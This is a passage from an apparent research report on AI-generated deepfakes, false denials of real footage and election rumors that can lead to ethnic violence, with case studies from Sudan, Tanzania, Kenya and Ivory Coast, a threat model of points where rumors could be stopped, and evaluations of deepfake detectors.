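Rallying worked best on the politician's own party, as the researchers expected, with a gain of 0.28 standard deviations after written stories. It also produced a gain of 0.17 among supporters of the other party, though the researchers had expected them to be unmoved or even to punish the politician for it.

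Two other results make the dividend look less like a product of AI. In one experiment, the uncertainty reply gained 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation, a difference that chance could explain. Lying politicians may simply be gaining what they have always gained from denials. In the last experiment, 44 percent of people who saw no reply believed that the politician had made the remark, against 36 and 35 percent of those who read the two denials. Earlier experiments, which asked a vaguer question, had found no clear drop in belief. Some people may therefore have believed the story and supported the politician anyway, perhaps because they liked the defiance.

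A fact-check shown straight after the denial wiped out the politician's gain, although in that experiment the gain was only 0.08 to begin with.

### From rude remarks to killings

The researchers based the wording of the uncertainty reply on statements by real officials who were denying state violence. Besides Dastis, they used Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, who had dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days". But nobody had been hurt in the stories they tested. Voters can decide that a rude remark doesn't matter more easily than they can with a massacre, but they also have a stronger motive to disbelieve evidence that their own side has killed someone. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

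The politicians were also out of office, because the researchers did not want to influence real votes. Few participants probably felt that their safety or their community's standing depended on a retired American politician. The gain among the other party's supporters is therefore a poor guide to how Luo voters, for example, would react to a Kikuyu minister's denial of a police shooting. Participants answered right after reading the denial, so the results don't show how long the gain lasted. No experiment used audio alone.

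Williamson points out in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* that the data come from before convincing deepfake tools were widely available. In 2022, a viewer who assumed that a video of a riot was real was nearly always right, and a politician who called it fake sounded desperate. Today, the same assumption will sometimes be wrong.

In 2024, Mauritius's prime minister dismissed genuine recordings as AI fakes. Voters still removed him from office, though he might have done worse without the denial.

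### Two recordings from Sudan

Sudan's army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been at war since April 2023 with the Rapid Support Forces, led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) compares how people on X reacted to a false claim that something was a deepfake and to an actual deepfake.

Mubarak Ardol, a politician, made the false claim in July 2023, when a leaked recording of him and two other political figures was circulating. In it, they gave controversial views of the 2018 revolution and some of its leaders. Ardol posted that opponents had made the recording with AI, and created uncertainty by adding that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even a dead person's. Investigations showed that the recording was authentic.

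Of 105 of the most-liked comments, 91.4 percent distrusted the denial, while only two accepted it and three were unsure. Some commenters pointed to the recording itself. One thought AI could not yet produce its overlapping voices and the sound of a navigation device in the background. Others pointed to Ardol, who they said had a bad reputation or was too unimportant for anyone to fake. The argument about AI's limits was reasonable in 2023 but is weak now.

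In March 2024, the news presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording in which Burhan seemed to order an attack on civilians. The Sudanese fact-checking group Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated. Of 106 top comments, 82.1 percent expressed distrust of Gould's post and 9.4 percent expressed trust. Mohamed labeled each distrustful comment with up to three reasons. Distrust of the source made up 37 percent of these labels, and AI only 10.3 percent.

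Another 16.4 percent of the labels went to people who accepted the recording but rejected Gould's description of it. One argued that the buildings Burhan mentioned stood near military sites, so it was better for the army to use them. The study counts this person as distrusting the post, although they believed the fake recording and defended the order in it. So the 82.1 percent overstates how many people recognized the recording as fake.

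Coded comments can show which arguments people make in public and which ones other users like, but not how many Sudanese believed Ardol. Most people don't use X, most users don't comment, and the platform chooses who sees a post. Mohamed also removed comments with profanity, which may have cut out some of the angriest. A denial can still help a politician despite a hostile reception. In the last American experiment, people who had read a denial were still more likely to believe the story than to disbelieve it, yet the denial increased support for the politician. Ardol may have reassured followers who never commented.

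Sometimes nobody can settle whether a recording is real. In November 2024, around the state election in Maharashtra, India, recordings circulated in which two opposition politicians, Supriya Sule and Nana Patole, seemed to discuss bitcoin. Both disowned the recordings. Daepp and colleagues cite India Today, which ran the clips through AI detection tools. A denial can produce a liar's dividend only if the recording is real, but until someone establishes that, an honest victim's denial sounds the same as a liar's. Schiff and colleagues warn that an honest politician may not be believed either, since people who trust video will trust a deepfake too.

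### When the public calls it fake

Claims of fakery can also hurt leaders. Late in 2018, President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke abroad and disappeared from public view. Around New Year, the government released a video to show that he was well, and critics called it a deepfake. On January 7, 2019, soldiers attempted a coup, which failed within hours. Schiff and colleagues write that the deepfake allegation helped spur the coup. The allegation can't have been the only reason, since the soldiers had reason to doubt that a man recovering from a stroke could govern. Bongo remained president until another coup in 2023.

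Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti was dead. When videos of him appeared, they said the man was a twin, a robot or an AI creation. Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumor. According to Mohamed, only 52.6 percent of the 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing that he had died believed it was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure. A third of the 557 people who answered a question about their feelings said they had been happy to hear of his death, so many respondents had a reason to prefer the rumor.

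Mohamed uses the term "perceived deepfake" for authentic material that its audience believes is AI-generated. Perceived deepfakes make it harder to stop a rumor on election night. In 2007, pictures of William Ruto alive would probably have convinced most people who saw them that the message about his death was false. The Sudanese survey suggests that many people today might call such pictures fake.

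### The mortuary in Dar es Salaam

Tanzania's government tried to discredit footage of people its forces had apparently killed. After the election of October 29, 2025, officials at first denied that any protesters had been killed, according to *‘Oh my God, this is our Tanzania’*, a CNN investigation by Mezzofiore, Madowo and Davey-Attlee. On November 14, President Samia Suluhu Hassan offered condolences in parliament and announced an inquiry.

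The next day Mange Kimambi, a Tanzanian activist in the United States, posted a video of bodies covering a floor. She said it had leaked from the mortuary at Mwananyamala, a government hospital in Dar es Salaam. The Chanzo (2025) reported that the health ministry called the video inauthentic, blamed "criminals with malicious intent", and reminded the public that sharing such content was illegal. The statement, as quoted, did not mention AI or explain how anyone had faked the scene.

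Tanzanians started checking the video themselves. Some compared the room with a 2024 video of the same mortuary and pictures of its 2014 renovation, and found similar features. Others said they recognized relatives or colleagues among the dead. One woman told CNN she had seen her brother's body in the video. He had died on the balcony of his home, and she said her family had been searching the city's mortuaries for him since November 1.

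Professional investigators reached the same conclusion. CNN matched the video to the hospital. AFP's *Tanzania doctor describes bodies taken from morgue as fresh protests loom* (2025) reports that some of the sheets carried the name of the government's Medical Stores Department, and that AFP found no sign of digital manipulation. The investigative site Bellingcat agreed. Amnesty International also verified the video and counted at least 70 bodies. The investigators could check the building and the sheets in the video, but a voice note would have had no such details to check.

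On November 23, two days after CNN published its report, government spokesman Gerson Msigwa went further than the ministry had. He accused foreign broadcasters of inciting hatred among Tanzanians and linked their reports to commercial rivals trying to damage the economy, according to The Chanzo's *Tanzania Slams CNN ‘Slander’ as ‘Information Warfare’ Over Post-Election Violence Report* (2025). This is the rallying strategy, with foreigners as the enemy. Paid influencers were posting the same message.

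Msigwa also criticized CNN for relying on "phone-captured pictures" instead of reporting from Tanzania, exploiting doubt that the authorities' censorship had helped create. The authorities had shut down the internet, and a doctor at another hospital told AFP that staff had their phones searched for photos and videos. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Post-Election Violence in Tanzania* (2025) describes a text message, reportedly from the police, that warned people not to share distressing images. Many people sent their footage to activists abroad, who posted it days or weeks later, often without the data that would show when it was filmed. The Centre's investigators examined 185 items and could establish the exact location of only 44.

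### What the official inquiry did with the images

Some of the doubt was justified. The commission of inquiry that Hassan appointed examined 450 still images and 880 video clips (Christopher, 2026, *Commission identifies five root causes of Oct 29 election violence*). Its chairman, Mohamed Chande Othman, said that some were authentic, that others came from foreign conflicts or had been altered with AI, and that this distortion had in some cases escalated tensions. One commissioner described images altered to add people to a crowd or to make a scene look like Dar es Salaam. Independent fact-checkers had also found recycled and AI-generated clips, and the Centre for Information Resilience could not confirm a story that foreign troops had come to help the government.

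But in their remarks in The Citizen's *Inquiry commission addresses Tanzania's election fatalities and viral images debate*, the commissioners do not say whether the Mwananyamala video is real, and the full report remains unpublished. Anyone who wants to can still believe that the video was one of the manipulated items. A list of the real images would have made this much harder.

The claim of mass graves is less certain than the mortuary video. CNN found satellite images of freshly disturbed ground near a cemetery at Kondo, outside Dar es Salaam, and two human rights groups said protesters were buried there. CNN wrote that the exact reason for the digging was unclear. The commission said scientific investigations had found no evidence of mass graves at the site, according to The Citizen's *Commission dismisses mass grave claims in Kondo, Kunduchi* (2026). The government may be right about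 Kondo and still be wrong about the mortuary, but officials can use one doubtful claim to discredit the rest of the same report.

The death toll is also disputed. The commission's count of 518 relied partly on figures from the health ministry, which had called the mortuary video a fabrication. Western diplomats have estimated between 1,000 and 2,000 deaths, according to Africanews' *Tanzania opposition rejects commission report into election violence* (2026). TRT Afrika's *Tanzania's post-election unrest left at least 518 dead* reports that the opposition said the inquiry could not be impartial when the government was "the primary suspect".

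### Did the denial work?

Without a survey, nobody can say how many Tanzanians believed the ministry. The official account changed from no killings to some casualties to at least 518 deaths. The denial did not persuade the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which cited CNN's report when it demanded an independent investigation.

Yet Hassan remains president, and in December she said that the force used had not been excessive. Human Rights Watch thinks the commission missed a chance to lay the foundation for accountability. Hassan's control of the state explains this better than doubt about any video. The American experiments measured support among voters, but Hassan had already won an election in which her main rivals could not run, so she did not need to change many minds.

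In such a country, a claim of fakery may be useful even if nobody believes it. It gives police a reason to threaten people who share the footage, and it gives loyal officials and friendly governments something to repeat. Public belief would matter more in a more competitive system such as Kenya's, where a president can lose office or a court can annul an election.

### Denial and ethnic grievance

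BBC's *How Tanzania police crushed election protests with lethal force* describes the protesters as mostly young people angry at a political system that one party has dominated since independence. They did not protest as members of an ethnic group, so the case is not direct evidence of how official denial affects relations between communities, but it does show how denial can affect the bereaved.

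Amnesty International spoke to relatives and friends who could not find the bodies of eight people who had died. One family buried a man's clothes and picture. The doctor who spoke to AFP said that weeks after the election, families were still coming to hospitals to ask for bodies, and that officials now threatened them with arrest. He said the families were "very angry" and planned to protest. Six months later, when the commission reported, the activist Maduhu William told DW that what it found "fragments society" and reminded grieving people that the government had not addressed their suffering.

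If most of the dead came from one ethnic group, their families would share churches, radio stations and messaging groups with many others who vote the same way. In Kisumu, in a mostly Luo part of western Kenya, police gunfire caused most of the deaths in the 2007-08 violence. If a minister had called the pictures of those bodies fake, many Luo would probably have taken it as an insult from a Kikuyu president's government as well as a lie about the police. They would also have had less reason to believe him the next time he denied a rumor, even if the rumor was false.

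Accusing an enemy of faking evidence could be more dangerous than only raising doubts about it. Hassan blamed foreigners for the unrest, but where parties follow ethnic lines, the obvious group to accuse is the rival community. A politician's supporters would then hear that their neighbors had invented the deaths they were mourning. Supporters who believed this would have no reason to sympathize with their neighbors and might mistake their anger for preparation to attack.

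This is an inference, because the killings, the missing bodies and the lack of prosecutions could each produce the same anger without any denial. There was already plenty of grievance in western Kenya after 2008, before officials could blame deepfakes. Denial might also prevent some violence for a time. The revenge killings in Naivasha followed true accounts from people who had fled the Rift Valley. Fewer men might have joined in if they had doubted those accounts, though the refugees themselves would have known the truth.

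A fairer test would compare opinions of the state and of rival groups in communities that suffered similar police shootings, some where officials admitted the deaths and others where they denied them. Researchers could also adapt the American experiments by showing people a real report of a killing in their own region, followed by an admission or a denial. They would have to wait for a calm period, because an official lie about local deaths could start trouble even in a survey.

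## How could a synthetic rumor spread and lead to violence in a contested election?

No known case includes every step from an AI-generated rumor to a killing, so people who want to prevent one have to work from partial examples, such as the forged recordings from Sudan and Pakistan, the false story that came before revenge attacks in Manipur, and Tanzania's denial of real killings. A threat model connects these examples by setting out who could cause harm, how, under what conditions, and where someone could stop it.

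Four threats seem most worth preparing for: a fabricated attack blamed on another group, a fake threat or order from a leader, a false result or fake official notice that appears before the results are declared, and real evidence of killings that officials dismiss as fake. All four depend on the same rumor channels.

### The rumor channels

Radio leads other news sources in Africa by a fairly narrow margin. In the latest Afrobarometer surveys, 59 percent of people said they got news from radio at least a few times a week, compared with 53 percent for television and 50 percent for social media. Radio was also the most accessible medium for women, rural people, and people with less money or schooling. However, its regular audience has shrunk by ten percentage points over a decade in the 28 countries with comparable surveys.

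Kenya has moved further from radio. Social media made up 39 percent of news consumption there in 2025, television 31 percent and radio 21 percent, according to Media Council of Kenya figures published by allAfrica. In the last three months of that year, Facebook had a reach of 69.9 percent, WhatsApp 56 percent and TikTok 29.7 percent (Wanyoike, 2026, *Kenya's most popular social media platforms*).

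Family and friends accounted for only 4 percent in the council's figures, but that is probably a poor guide to how rumors spread. When an uncle forwards a voice note to the family's WhatsApp group, the news comes from both social media and a relative, and people may believe it because he sent it.

People form messaging groups around ties they already have. Mwamisi (2026), in *Kenya’s challenge no longer simply fake news but industrial-scale production*, lists family groups, alumni forums, church networks, community platforms and savings-club chats. In this opinion piece, which gives no counts, Mwamisi writes that almost every week a poster or video credits a prominent politician with a statement or an alliance that doesn't exist. Family and home-area groups in Kenya probably contain mostly one ethnic community, while alumni and workplace groups are more likely to be mixed. In a group of mostly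 one community, a false story about neighbors from another can circulate without reaching anyone who knows it is false. In a mixed group, someone may object, but the people accused may also see the story and have reason to be afraid.

People who are offline hear stories in markets, bars and places of worship. *Misinformation Across Digital Divides* (Gadjanova, Lynch and Saibu, 2025) calls this "pavement media", a term that covers conversation, sermons, songs and graffiti. Based on research in northern Ghana, it argues that pavement media is a key part of how misinformation spreads where internet access is uneven. Relatively few people need to start the process. In Afrobarometer's surveys, only 6 percent said they had posted about politics or community affairs on social media in the past year, though some may not have counted forwarding a message to a private group.

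People abroad can also spread rumors, and during an internet shutdown they may be the main channel. Tanzanians sent footage of the 2025 killings to activists overseas, who posted it online. False stories can reach people in the country the same way.

### How a story loses its source

In May 2025, a false report of a coup in Ivory Coast spread across several of these channels. The earliest popular post came from Harouna Sawadogo, an activist in neighboring Burkina Faso with 200,000 TikTok followers, according to the BBC's *Why 'pan-Africanist' influencers pushed rumours of a coup* (2025). On May 19, Sawadogo urged Ivorian soldiers to rise up. An hour later he posted a second video with a caption saying a coup was under way, but its footage of gunfire came from the tensions between India and Pakistan.

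The next day, users outside French-speaking West Africa spread the story to English speakers in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. YouTube reports, some AI-generated and others with human presenters, drew millions of views. Mafalda Marchioro, a management consultant in Abidjan, woke up to messages from friends overseas asking whether she was safe. The rumor had started abroad, and it reached her through people she had reason to trust.

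People also attached genuine footage to the story. DUBAWA's *Ivory Coast on fire* traced one clip that an X user had captioned as an Ivorian revolution. On Facebook, a caption dated May 20 linked the same scene to a clash between young people from two parts of Abobo, a district of Abidjan. A longer copy on YouTube had no caption. The footage was real, recent and from the right city, but the X caption gave a different explanation of it.

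A story usually loses some information each time it moves from one channel to another. A screenshot leaves out the comments in which people objected. A downloaded video may lose the name of the account that posted it and any label the platform showed beside it. When a listener describes the video on a radio phone-in, the audience can't check the footage for signs of forgery. By the time people discuss the story at the market, they may remember only that somebody saw a video of it.

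In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) calls such jumps "breakout moments" and uses them to rank influence operations. A Category One operation stays in one community on one platform. Higher categories cover operations that reach several communities and platforms, then mainstream media, then celebrities or politicians. An operation reaches Category Six if it causes a policy response or other concrete action, or if it includes a call for violence. Nimmo advises exposing an operation in Category Three, when it has spread across platforms but journalists have not yet covered it.

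Few of the AI-assisted operations that companies have caught reached a wide audience by their own efforts. Anthropic removed a Turkish-linked commercial platform that ran about a thousand fake X accounts and used electoral data to exploit tensions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. Anthropic found no evidence that the content had spread into real communities. In Bangladesh, one operator used Claude to write at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in support of the Awami League, for livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic saw matching videos on several channels across three platforms, but no sign of a wider audience. The operator scheduled videos a month ahead, so they could not describe a killing on the day it happened.

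Breakout is a less reliable measure of the risk of local violence. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that Nimmo's scale suits operations that try to go viral but has limits for those that don't need wide exposure. A false story about one village doesn't need it, since the story could lead to an attack even if it stayed in three WhatsApp groups and contained no call for violence. For a peace worker, the number of views therefore matters less than who vouched for the story and whether it has reached people who could act on it.

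### A fabricated attack blamed on another group

This threat has the best evidence, although the clearest cases involved old pictures rather than AI. In May 2021, a Facebook account called "Succès" posted a video that supposedly showed Ivorian migrants under attack in Niger, according to African Arguments' *The genocide that never was and the rise of fake news*. The footage came from a 2019 Nigerian army raid on the jihadist group Boko Haram. *One killed, many injured in Ivory Coast xenophobic violence* (AFP, published in Inquirer, 2021) reports that people in Abidjan then attacked Niger nationals living there, killing one and injuring several others.

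No election was under way, and the victims were foreigners rather than a rival group of voters. But the sequence of events resembles that in Manipur in 2023, where attackers spoke of revenge for a rape and murder that had not happened. In both places, the crime had supposedly happened too far away for most people who heard the rumor to check, while the people attacked for it were nearby.

A police commander who sends every officer to the scene of the alleged attack may leave the people in most danger unprotected. They are members of the accused group who live elsewhere as a minority among people who identify with the supposed victims.

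Several kinds of people could gain from a fabricated report of an attack, and they need not want anyone to die. Organizers of violence may want their neighbors' land, cattle or houses. A politician may want a frightened community to vote together, or rival voters to leave the district before polling day. Others only want an audience. The Kenyan YouTuber Godfrey Otieno, who repeated the Ivorian coup story to more than 200,000 viewers and later apologized, told the BBC that he makes money from some of his videos.

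The familiar conditions for a rumor to lead to violence are recent violence or fear of it, men who can gather quickly under a leader, and police who are absent or take sides. A real killing nearby makes a fake report much easier to believe. In Nigeria, the AI-generated news bulletin about soldiers guarding cattle appeared days after the massacre at Yelwata.

The rumor then spreads through home-area groups to a trusted local person. The danger comes when that person vouches for it and men begin to gather. There may be very little time to intervene. The Abidjan video spread on a Wednesday, and the attacks had taken place by Friday.

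Investigators have observed a false story of an attack followed by revenge and, in a separate case, an AI fake that exploited a real massacre. The idea that an AI fake would cause an attack that an old video would not is conjecture. AI fakes are easier to tailor to a particular village and harder to trace, but in Manipur even a traceable photograph was corrected too late.

### A fake threat or order from a leader

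A forged recording of a leader could frighten the leader's enemies or appear to give orders to the leader's followers. Frightening enemies is probably easier, because they already expect the worst and can't ask the leader whether the recording is real. Members of an organized militia can check with their commander or someone who knows the commander. A voice note is also unlikely to replace the face-to-face recruiting that drew in most of the Rwandan prisoners Straus interviewed, but an organizer who already wanted an attack might play one to hesitant men as proof that the leader had given permission.

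Real endorsements of violence have had terrible effects, as when the Rwandan president visited Maraba. No violence is known to have followed a synthetic order, although people have forged recordings that could serve as one, such as the fake Burhan recording from Sudan. *The Role and Potential of Artificial Intelligence in Extremist Fuelled Election Misinformation* (Effoduh, 2024) reports that deepfakes of politicians making inflammatory statements bombarded Kenyans in 2021, but it does not identify any of the videos or any attack that followed them.

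A rival might forge such a recording to get a leader arrested or abandoned by allies. Security forces could use one as a reason to raid the opposition's offices, whoever made it.

For the forgery to work, the words must sound like something the leader would say. Kenyans have heard real speeches about "madoadoa", so they would find some forgeries plausible. The leader also has to be hard to reach. A forged message in Bobi Wine's voice would have been very difficult to disprove on the night he went missing during Uganda's internet shutdown. Rumors are also harder to disprove when officials stay silent. After Ivory Coast's prime minister, Hamed Bakayoko, died in March 2021, the public got little information, and an anonymous account's baseless claim that the president's brother had poisoned him spread widely, African Arguments reports.

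The dangerous period lasts from when the recording first appears until the leader denies it in a way that both followers and enemies believe. The leader is the person best able to stop the rumor, but might be slow to deny it because the threat is useful or because a denial would look weak to supporters. Local deputies, clergy and elders who speak to the leader directly may then be the only people who can stop the rumor.

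### A false result or official notice before the declaration

If a party's supporters already believe it has won, a real loss will look like theft. A losing party therefore gains from falsely claiming victory early, and a winning party may also claim victory early to make the outcome seem settled. Pakistan's PTI did something close to this in 2024 when it released Imran Khan's openly AI-generated victory speech.

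Forged official documents are already in use. *When Democracy Gets Deepfaked* (2026), by Forus, an international network of civil society groups, describes a fake technical note in Kenya that carried the name of the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, which advises election authorities. The note falsely claimed that voting influence had shifted to minority counties, and Forus believes the aim was to break up voting coalitions. Such a document can be forged without AI. AI would matter more for cloning an electoral commissioner's voice or producing a convincing results bulletin, but Forus mentions the cloned voice only as something now possible.

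The necessary conditions are a close race, a slow count and an electoral commission that many people distrust. Nigeria holds its next general election in 2027. Forus reports that in a survey after the 2023 vote, 63 percent of respondents had no confidence in the commission's tally. A missing result makes things worse, because people who have heard nothing official for a day have little to compare with the figures in their party's WhatsApp group.

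A false result would probably spread from party groups to a candidate or party official who repeats it, and then to radio. Supporters would come out to celebrate, some passing through the other side's neighborhoods. A fabricated national result could bring people into the streets in many towns on the same evening, whereas a fabricated attack frightens one district. Granovetter's model implies that a riot somewhere is much more likely when there are many gatherings.

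The most dangerous moment would probably come later, when the official declaration contradicts the false one and crowds are already outside. Kibera was burning within an hour of Kenya's 2007 declaration, but people there were reacting to a count that really was flawed. A fabricated result might not affect voters as strongly. This later stage is conjecture. If violence did break out, police gunfire might kill more people than neighbors would, as it did in Kisumu.

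Public figures that anyone can add up would remove much of the ambiguity, as Kenya's online results forms probably did in 2022.

### Real killings dismissed as fake

Officers who have shot people, and the politicians they answer to, gain the most when the public doubts footage of the shootings. Denying that the footage is real works best where the state has cut off the internet, controls the bodies and can punish people who share pictures. Investigators have documented this sequence in Tanzania, where people filmed the shootings, activists abroad posted about them, officials denied them and bereaved families were threatened.

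The final step, in which official denial leads to violence between ethnic groups, remains conjecture. It would require most of the dead to come from one community, and that community to see the government as belonging to another. Violence could then break out long after the vote. Funerals are dangerous moments, especially if the authorities withhold bodies. So is the publication of an official report, because bereaved families learn whether the state admits what it did.

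False claims of fakery could also hurt people who are still alive. A district commander who has seen twenty fake videos of burning villages may wait for someone to verify a real one before sending a patrol. Responding to a false alarm usually wastes some fuel and a few hours, so it is reasonable to send the patrol first and verify the video on the way.

Some reports of threats in the Tana Delta seem to have been attempts to turn the police against a rival village. Patrols would be harder to exploit in this way if they visited both communities and did not search either one because of a video alone.

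### Warning signs and places to intervene

Some warnings come many months before an election. Capital FM's *Digital Posts Carry Same Legal Consequences As Public Speeches* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission, the state body responsible for ethnic relations, warned of rising hate speech and ethnic incitement. According to Forus, the EU-funded project Trust Lab identified 17 major coordinated disinformation campaigns in Kenya in 2025. Deepfakes and forged documents targeted the Kikuyu in particular. An AI-generated video meant to humiliate Dorcas Gachagua, the wife of the former deputy president, had more than 163,000 views.

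Such reports describe the national mood but don't identify which town is in danger or when. The more specific signs listed here are inferences from the cases, and nobody has tested how well they predict violence.

| Threat | Warning signs | Where someone could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated attack | The same clip appears with different place names; minority families send their children away; men buy fuel or block roads | A trusted resident of the named place looks and reports back; elders on both sides phone each other; radio presenters hold the claim until someone confirms it; police protect the accused group's homes |
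| Fake order or threat | A "leaked" recording appears with no clear origin; the leader is out of contact; local organizers call meetings about it | The leader denies it on the air, and deputies repeat the denial in person |
| False result or notice | Parties publish their own totals; the count stops without explanation; crowds form around tallying centers | The commission posts every polling station's form; party leaders agree in advance to wait; police commanders forbid live fire against crowds |
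| Real killings dismissed | Officials call footage fake without giving reasons; hospital staff face threats; families can't recover bodies | The authorities release the bodies; independent doctors examine them; investigators publish a list of the images they have verified |

Several of these interventions work whether or not the rumor is true. If men are blocking a road because of a voice note, the police can clear the road before anyone knows who made the recording.

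### Does a flood of rumors raise the risk?

Generative AI makes it easy to produce many more rumors. Whether ten times as many would be far more dangerous depends on why most rumors never lead to violence. A calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose that each rumor in an election independently has a 0.05 percent chance of starting violence. The chance that none of N rumors does so is 0.9995^N, so the chance of violence is 1 − 0.9995^N, which is 9.5 percent with 200 rumors and 63 percent with 2,000.

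Now suppose instead that violence is possible only where local conditions allow it, such as recent clashes and partisan police, and that there is a 10 percent chance these conditions exist. Where they exist, each rumor has a 0.5 percent chance of starting violence. The chance of violence after N rumors is then 0.10 × (1 − 0.995^N). A single rumor still has a 0.05 percent chance of starting violence (10 percent of 0.5 percent), but the total chance now can't exceed 10 percent, however many rumors spread.

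| Number of rumors | Each rumor independent | Violence possible only under local conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 2,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 20,000 | Almost 100% | 10% |

Rumors can't start violence when the conditions for it are missing. The risk therefore can't exceed 10 percent, the chance that those conditions exist, no matter how many rumors spread or how realistic they are. If realistic AI video doubled each rumor's chance of starting violence under those conditions to 1 percent, the risk from 200 rumors would rise from 6.3 to 8.7 percent.

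At 2,000 rumors, removing half of them would lower the risk only from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent would require removing about 93 percent of them. Halving the chance that the conditions exist, for example by replacing partisan police, would also lower the risk to 5 percent, without removing any rumors. Where only 20 rumors circulate, removing half of them roughly halves the risk. Additional AI-generated rumors should therefore raise the risk most in places that previously had few rumors, and least in a national campaign that already has thousands.

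In May 2016, a Russian troll operation secretly organized two opposing rallies in Houston, Texas, one against an Islamic center and one against the first rally. According to a local journalist, an invitation to one of them encouraged people to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters turned up. Nimmo at first assumed that the operation had succeeded, but now points out that nobody can judge this without knowing what the trolls wanted. Whatever their aim, bringing the two hostile groups together did not lead to violence.

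The calculation makes simplifications that could matter. Rumors are not independent, since one story about an attack makes the next easier to believe, and conditions vary by degree. Most important, rumors can help create those conditions. Months of false stories about a corrupt commission or an armed neighbor could leave people more distrustful and afraid by election night, raising the 10 percent to 15 or 20. In that case, more rumors would raise the limit itself. Nobody has measured any of these quantities.

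The 10 percent limit also applies only to a single place. If 20 districts each had an independent 10 percent chance of having the conditions, the chance that at least one of them did would be 88 percent. Violence somewhere in the country can therefore be quite likely during a national election even though each district will probably stay calm, and prevention workers have to guess where it will occur.

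## Can false content be identified and corrected before people act on it?

Fact-checkers can usually find out within a day or two whether an alarming story is false. That was too late in Manipur and Abidjan, where attacks came within about two days of the false stories. A correction can prevent violence only if would-be attackers hear it in time and believe it. Software can speed up the checking, but much of the delay comes before and after it.

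### Where the hours go

Time passes before checking can even begin, because fact-checkers depend on members of closed WhatsApp groups to send them what is circulating there.

Someone also has to understand a message to identify it as false. Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026) describes a platform moderator who spoke Amharic but had to judge videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages. He usually left a video up if the pictures looked harmless and nobody had complained, and he took it down if many people had reported it. A moderator who doesn't understand a voice note has no pictures to judge it by.

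To check a suspicious video, journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups can ask the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force to put them in touch with forensic experts. WITNESS, an organization that helps people use video to defend human rights, launched the force in 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*. An expert can establish whether a video is synthetic, but on election night it is more urgent to know whether anyone is attacking a village, and a phone call to a resident may answer that sooner.

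The correction then has to go out through the same channels as the rumor. A fact-check on a website won't reach a family group chat whose members never visit the site, and an official who seeks a superior's approval first can delay the correction by hours. The people accused in the rumor need a different message, because knowing that the story is false won't protect them. They need to know that their neighbors believe it and whether the police are coming.

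### How detectors work

A deepfake detector is usually a classifier, a program that developers train on many real and fake examples to tell them apart. Fakes can carry faint traces of the software that made them, such as regular patterns in the fine detail of a picture or lips slightly out of sync with the sound. The program gives each new file a score and labels it fake if the score is above a chosen threshold.

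Messaging apps compress pictures and voice notes to save data, mainly by discarding fine detail, which can remove the traces that detectors look for. New generators also leave different traces from those in the detectors' training examples. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025), which presents a test collection from Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS, notes that most existing collections consist mainly of older kinds of fakes.

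Classifiers also do worse on people who rarely appear in the training data. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites two studies from 2021. One found large gaps in error rates between racial groups, and the other found lower accuracy on darker skin. The Internet Governance Forum's *Detection Access Towards a Resilient Digital Space* (2025) adds that tools often lack data on local languages and knowledge of local forms of manipulation.

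### Tests on real political fakes

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, mostly about American politics. They used each tool as an ordinary person would, without adjusting it. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a tool rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item, so guessing would score 50 percent.

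The best detectors from universities and government programs scored 75 percent on images and 74 percent on video. Four commercial tools scored above 94 percent on images, but the best of the three that handled video reached only 78 percent. GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, scored 97 percent on images and 85 percent on video. Lin and colleagues suggest that such models may do well partly because they can search the web, where they may find an existing fact-check. A fact-check probably won't exist yet an hour after a clip appears.

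These scores make the tools look more accurate than the verdicts a user would see. About four in five of the videos were fake, so a program that called every video fake would have been right 81.5 percent of the time. All three commercial tools did worse. Based on the published percentages, Hive Moderation labeled 93 of the 141 fake videos real and three of the 32 real videos fake. The article describes the opposite pattern of errors for Hive, which doesn't fit its own figures. Another tool, AI or Not, caught 117 of the fakes but labeled 19 of the 32 real videos fake. Errors of that kind would give a government an excuse to dismiss real footage of a killing.

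Even a good tool produces many false alarms when most of the material is genuine. Reality Defender, the most accurate on images, missed 11 of 199 fakes and wrongly flagged four of 32 genuine pictures. At those error rates, if ten of 100 images were AI-generated, it would flag about nine of the fakes and 11 genuine pictures. Thirty-two genuine pictures are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, but even if it were half as high, more than a third of the flagged pictures would be genuine.

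Lin and colleagues also blurred, rotated and compressed the files, and most scores changed by less than a tenth. They think this is because processing by social media platforms had already done any damage. One commercial tool rejected files in which it found no face, or only a very small one, so it couldn't judge a picture of a burning church. Looking for traces of AI also doesn't help against a cheapfake such as the photograph from Manipur.

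### Voices, and languages other than English

Lin and colleagues did not test audio, which matters more where people share voice notes and listen to radio. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 publicly available detectors on 2,732 hours of artificial speech that the researchers generated in 66 languages. They set each detector's threshold using other speech collections, then counted how many of the new fakes it caught. The medians below come from their results for each detector.

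| Language | Median share of fakes caught | Detectors that caught fewer than 10% |
|---|---|---|
| English | 13% | 3 of 11 |
| Hindi | 7% | 7 of 11 |
| Manipuri | 91% | 1 of 11 |
| Nepali | 27% | 4 of 11 |
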